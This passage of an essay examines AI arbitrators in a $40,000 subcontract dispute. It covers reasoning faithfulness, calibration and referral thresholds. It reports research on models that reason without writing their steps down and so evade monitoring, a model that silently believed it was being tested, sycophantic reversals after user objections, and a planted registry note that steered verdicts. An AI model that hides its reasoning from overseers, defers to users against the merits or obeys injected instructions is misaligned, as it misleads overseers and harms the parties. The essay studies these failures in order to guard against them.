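Someone could object that the contractor needs good reasons, not an account of how the software found them. Judges, too, may begin with a hunch and then look for a justification. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that every step in a legal decision must be justifiable, so that the parties and the public can examine it. A step can be justifiable regardless of where the idea came from.

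This objection holds when only one result is justifiable. But when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models contradicted themselves about who should win an appeal, an expert found nothing unsound in either analysis. If the AI could have written an equally good award for the contractor, the quality of its reasons can't explain why the contractor lost. The real cause might have been an argument about the email, the order of the documents or the company's name, which is why faithfulness matters most in close cases.

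### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Working notes may become less informative as models improve. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. In one of the measurements, reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

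A model that has to write out its steps leaves some record of them, but one that can work through them without writing them out could settle the $40,000 dispute first and then compose suitable reasons. The maths result doesn't show that models do this in contract cases, but it makes the notes weaker evidence that nothing else influenced the award.

Researchers are trying to read the reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method uncovered cases in which the model believed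 it was being tested but did not say so.

An institution might want to use such a tool to check whether its AI arbitrator was thinking about the contractor's size. But the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible description could be wrong. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's internal activity, because more of the model's thinking is not written down.

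For now, the main check should be to change the file and run the case again, which works whether or not the model writes down its reasoning. The tester must allow for awards with more than one sufficient ground. Suppose the stated grounds are that the site manager ordered the work by email, and that the contractor would owe the money anyway because its director watched the work and let it continue. With all the evidence, the subcontractor wins all 20 runs. It wins 19 when only the email is removed and 18 when only the evidence about the director is removed. That doesn't make either ground a pretence, because each was enough without the other. If the subcontractor wins only 2 runs with both removed, the stated reasons account for the result. If it still wins 15, the result depends mostly on something else in the file.

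### Evidence that should change the verdict

Suppose the AI's draft rejects the claim because nothing shows that anyone ordered the extra work. The verdict should change if the subcontractor then finds a work order signed by the site manager, but not if the subcontractor merely hires a better writer to describe the same emails.

A tester has to make sure that an added fact really is decisive. *PROSE* (2026) turns incriminating facts in Chinese criminal cases into exculpatory ones. Its checklist asks whether the new fact satisfies the legal rule, covers everything the defendant did and happened no later than the offence. Similar care for the $40,000 claim would give a set of tests like this, assuming that the site manager had authority to order the work:

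| Change to the file | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| A signed order, dated before the work and covering all of it | Yes, the subcontractor should win |
| A signed order covering half of the work | Yes, but only for that half |
| A signed order for a different building | No |
| An order signed after the work was finished | Only if it confirms an earlier instruction or accepts the charge |
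| The same emails, described more eloquently | No |
| The same argument, sent five times | No |

A system that always follows the latest document would pass the first test and fail the third, and one that never changes its verdict would do the reverse. An institution should therefore publish both how often the verdict changes when it should and how often it changes when it shouldn't.

### How much a better advocate helps

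Suttle and Lillis measured the effect of advocacy in their 15 split appeals. Four AI models wrote the arguments and were randomly assigned to sides. If only the merits had counted, each would have won about half the time. Instead, stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time, and about 72% of the time with GPT-5.1 as judge.

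The least persuadable judge was a version of GPT-5-nano, but apparently only because it decided partly at random. It changed the winner in 58% of trials when the parties swapped places. A low persuadability score therefore means little unless the judge also responds to good arguments.

A stronger advocate may deserve to win more often if it finds a legal point that the other missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the AI advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have closed most of the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. When an advocate with the summary faced the same advocate without it, the first won slightly more often in all eight match-ups. Legal content seems to matter, but presentation probably accounts for much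 of the stronger advocates' advantage.

It is hard to say how much of that advantage is improper. Two law graduates who compared the same arguments agreed on the better one in only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. But neither ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate, while the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges were apparently responding to something the graduates did not consider important.

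If an AI arbitrator is swayed by how well a case is argued, a subcontractor that writes its case with an old free chatbot could be at a disadvantage against a contractor that uses the best model available. The arbitration institution could have its own system write the strongest argument for each side from the same file, then compare the resulting verdict with the one based on the parties' own submissions. If the verdicts differed, the human arbitrator would look for the reason. She might find that one company had missed a clause, or that the two sets of arguments differed only in how they were written.

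### Objections after a decision

Suttle and Lillis also tested how often a model changes its decision after reading an argument for the other side. In one version, the model received the argument with no record of its earlier decision. In the other, the argument arrived as a user's reply to that decision. The table gives the share of trials in which the model changed sides.

| Model | Argument alone | Reply to its own decision |
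|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (reasoning) | 74% | 46% |
| Magistral Small | 86% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to change sides when the argument came as an objection from a user. The argument was no better, so the model was probably deferring to the user. DeepSeek 3.1, by contrast, became harder to persuade once it had taken a side.

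This matters for any procedure that lets parties comment on a draft award, because the loser has much more reason to object than the winner. With a system like Claude Sonnet 4.5, the contractor might reverse a $40,000 award just by replying to it. It would be safer for the institution to add the objection and the other side's answer to the file, then have a fresh copy of the model decide the whole case, than to send the objection to the system as a message about its own draft. Suttle and Lillis found that hearing both sides largely removes the tendency to side with the user, since there is no single user to agree with.

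Each model in this experiment faced one objection, in a case on which real judges had disagreed, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake. Objections that are plainly wrong, or that a party keeps repeating, are a separate problem. There is some reason to worry about them, because *When Truth Is Overridden* found that models tended to agree with users' mistaken opinions.

An institution could measure this with 100 draft awards, 10 of which contain a planted error. A party would object correctly to those 10 and wrongly to the other 90, repeating each objection five times without adding anything new. The results might look like this:

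| System | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong awards at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 2 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 8 |
| Compliant | 10 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 30 |
| Responsive | 9 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 3 |

The compliant system corrects all its original errors but makes so many new ones that it ends up with three times as many wrong awards as it started with. Parties might still rate it highly for listening.

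Hidden instructions are a cruder kind of pressure. Sadhu and colleagues tested five models on human rights cases, adding to the facts a fake registry note that told the model to find a violation. The models' verdicts matched the note 73% to 96% of the time. Half of the cases were violations, so a model that ignored the note and decided every case correctly would have matched it 50% of the time. Even so, the results support screening submissions for hidden instructions.

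### Whether confidence matches correctness

An AI arbitrator is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts that it is 90% sure about, about 90% should be correct. Suppose an institution tests its system on 1,000 invented disputes with known answers:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 485 | 97% |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% |
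| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The system is overconfident by 1, 5 and 10 percentage points in the three groups. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group, is (500 × 1 + 300 × 5 + 200 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 4 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured calibration on a legal task. Models read a passage from an American court opinion that cited an earlier case, and chose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage cited. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, had a calibration error of 5.6 points. The small general-purpose model Qwen3-8B had an error of 50.4 points, too large for its confidence to be useful. After Demir trained Qwen3-8B to imitate Jev's probabilities, its error fell to 2.5 points.

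The retrained model still answered only 64% of the questions correctly, so good calibration doesn't make a model accurate. It only helps people judge how far to rely on each answer. Demir also cites studies in which models like Jev often overstated the probability of the answer they ranked highest, and in which Jev's confidence could stay high even without any relevant information.

The same experiment tested whether models detect that the correct answer is missing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a wrong one, and every question included the option "none of these". Six models that write text picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Jev did so in 30%, but it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that had a correct holding, compared with less than 8% for each of the six.

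Most of these models were cheap and used little reasoning, so a leading model might do better. But among the six, the more expensive models were not reliably more cautious. An AI arbitrator would face a similar problem if the site log for March were missing. A careful human would ask for it, while a model that tends to pick from the available answers might decide the case using February's log.

### What the system should be confident about

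Linna and Linna point out that judges must reach a verdict even when the evidence is insufficient, and that the burden of proof settles such cases. An AI arbitrator that ignored this rule could misjudge its own uncertainty.

Whether an AI arbitrator refers a case to a human should depend on how likely its verdict is to be right, given the file and the burden of proof. Suppose a subcontractor claims for extra work, and the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that the site manager ordered it. The subcontractor usually has to show that this is more likely than not, so the AI should be fairly confident that the claim fails. Referring the case because the AI was "only 30% sure" would confuse doubt about the facts with doubt about the verdict. At 52%, the subcontractor wins, but a slightly different reading of one email would reverse the result, so there is a stronger reason to refer the case.

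### Choosing a threshold for referral

The institution could send every case below a set confidence level to a human arbitrator, who would decide it without seeing an AI draft. Suppose that, in the 1,000 test disputes, human arbitrators would be right in 95% of the cases in the most confident group, 88% in the middle group and 75% in the least confident group. Suppose also that a case takes 30 days with the AI and 60 with a human, the lower ends of the AAA's projections.

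| Policy | Wrong decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides every case | 140 | 30 days |
| A human decides cases below 80% confidence | 110 | 36 days |
| A human decides cases below 95% confidence | 101 | 45 days |
| A human decides every case | 111 | 60 days |

The lower threshold prevents 30 wrong decisions and adds 6 days to the average case. Raising it to 95% prevents only 9 more and adds another 9 days. Parties could reasonably disagree about whether the extra delay is worth it. Two companies with many small invoices might choose the lower threshold, while an employee who could lose a year's wages might choose the higher one. In this invented example, either threshold gives slightly fewer wrong decisions than sending everything to a human.

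A confidence threshold works only if the system is less confident about the cases it gets wrong. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this from calibration. If a system overstated its confidence everywhere but still ranked cases correctly, the institution could raise the threshold. If it were equally confident about its good and bad verdicts, no threshold would help. But a party that sees the confidence score needs the score to be accurate.

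An institution can also choose a threshold to keep errors below a set limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does this by measuring the error rate on test cases and adding a margin for chance. Suppose the institution will accept wrong verdicts in at most 5% of the cases its AI decides. If the AI gets 12 wrong out of 400 test cases above the threshold, the observed rate is 3%, and the institution can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 4.8%. If it gets 16 wrong, the observed rate is 4%, but the upper limit is about 6%, so the institution would have to raise the threshold. The guarantee holds only while new disputes resemble the test cases, so a change such as a new standard contract could invalidate it.

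An arbitration service can also refer a case to a person when two systems disagree. Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of the questions that Demir set aside for evaluation. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 questions, there were 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more unnecessary reviews. If a wrong citation was treated as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. An arbitration service that referred half its cases would lose much of its advantage in speed and price.

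### Cases to refer whatever the confidence

A confidence threshold can't catch mistakes that the system makes with high confidence, so some disputes should go to a human automatically. These could include disputes that involve an alleged forgery, a key document that neither side can produce, or a contract unlike any in the tests. Linna and Linna recommend starting with simple cases and extending AI to complex ones later. They doubt that training on legal texts helps a model judge whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time. The dispute over what the site manager said on site is partly of that kind.

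Parties could also try to manipulate referral. A contractor that gains from delay might raise six weak defences instead of one good one, hoping to make the AI less confident. The institution could discourage this by setting a firm deadline for referred cases and letting the arbitrator charge the extra cost to a party that deliberately created the confusion.

The confident verdicts need checking too, since an arbitrator who knows that the system is 98% sure may barely read the draft. The institution could send a random sample of those cases to a human who has not seen the AI's verdict. If the system's accuracy in this group fell from 97% to 90% after an update, 100 sampled cases would contain about 10 wrong verdicts instead of 3, which is enough to prompt an investigation. A sample of 20 would contain about two instead of one or none, which is too small a difference to show that accuracy had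 fallen.
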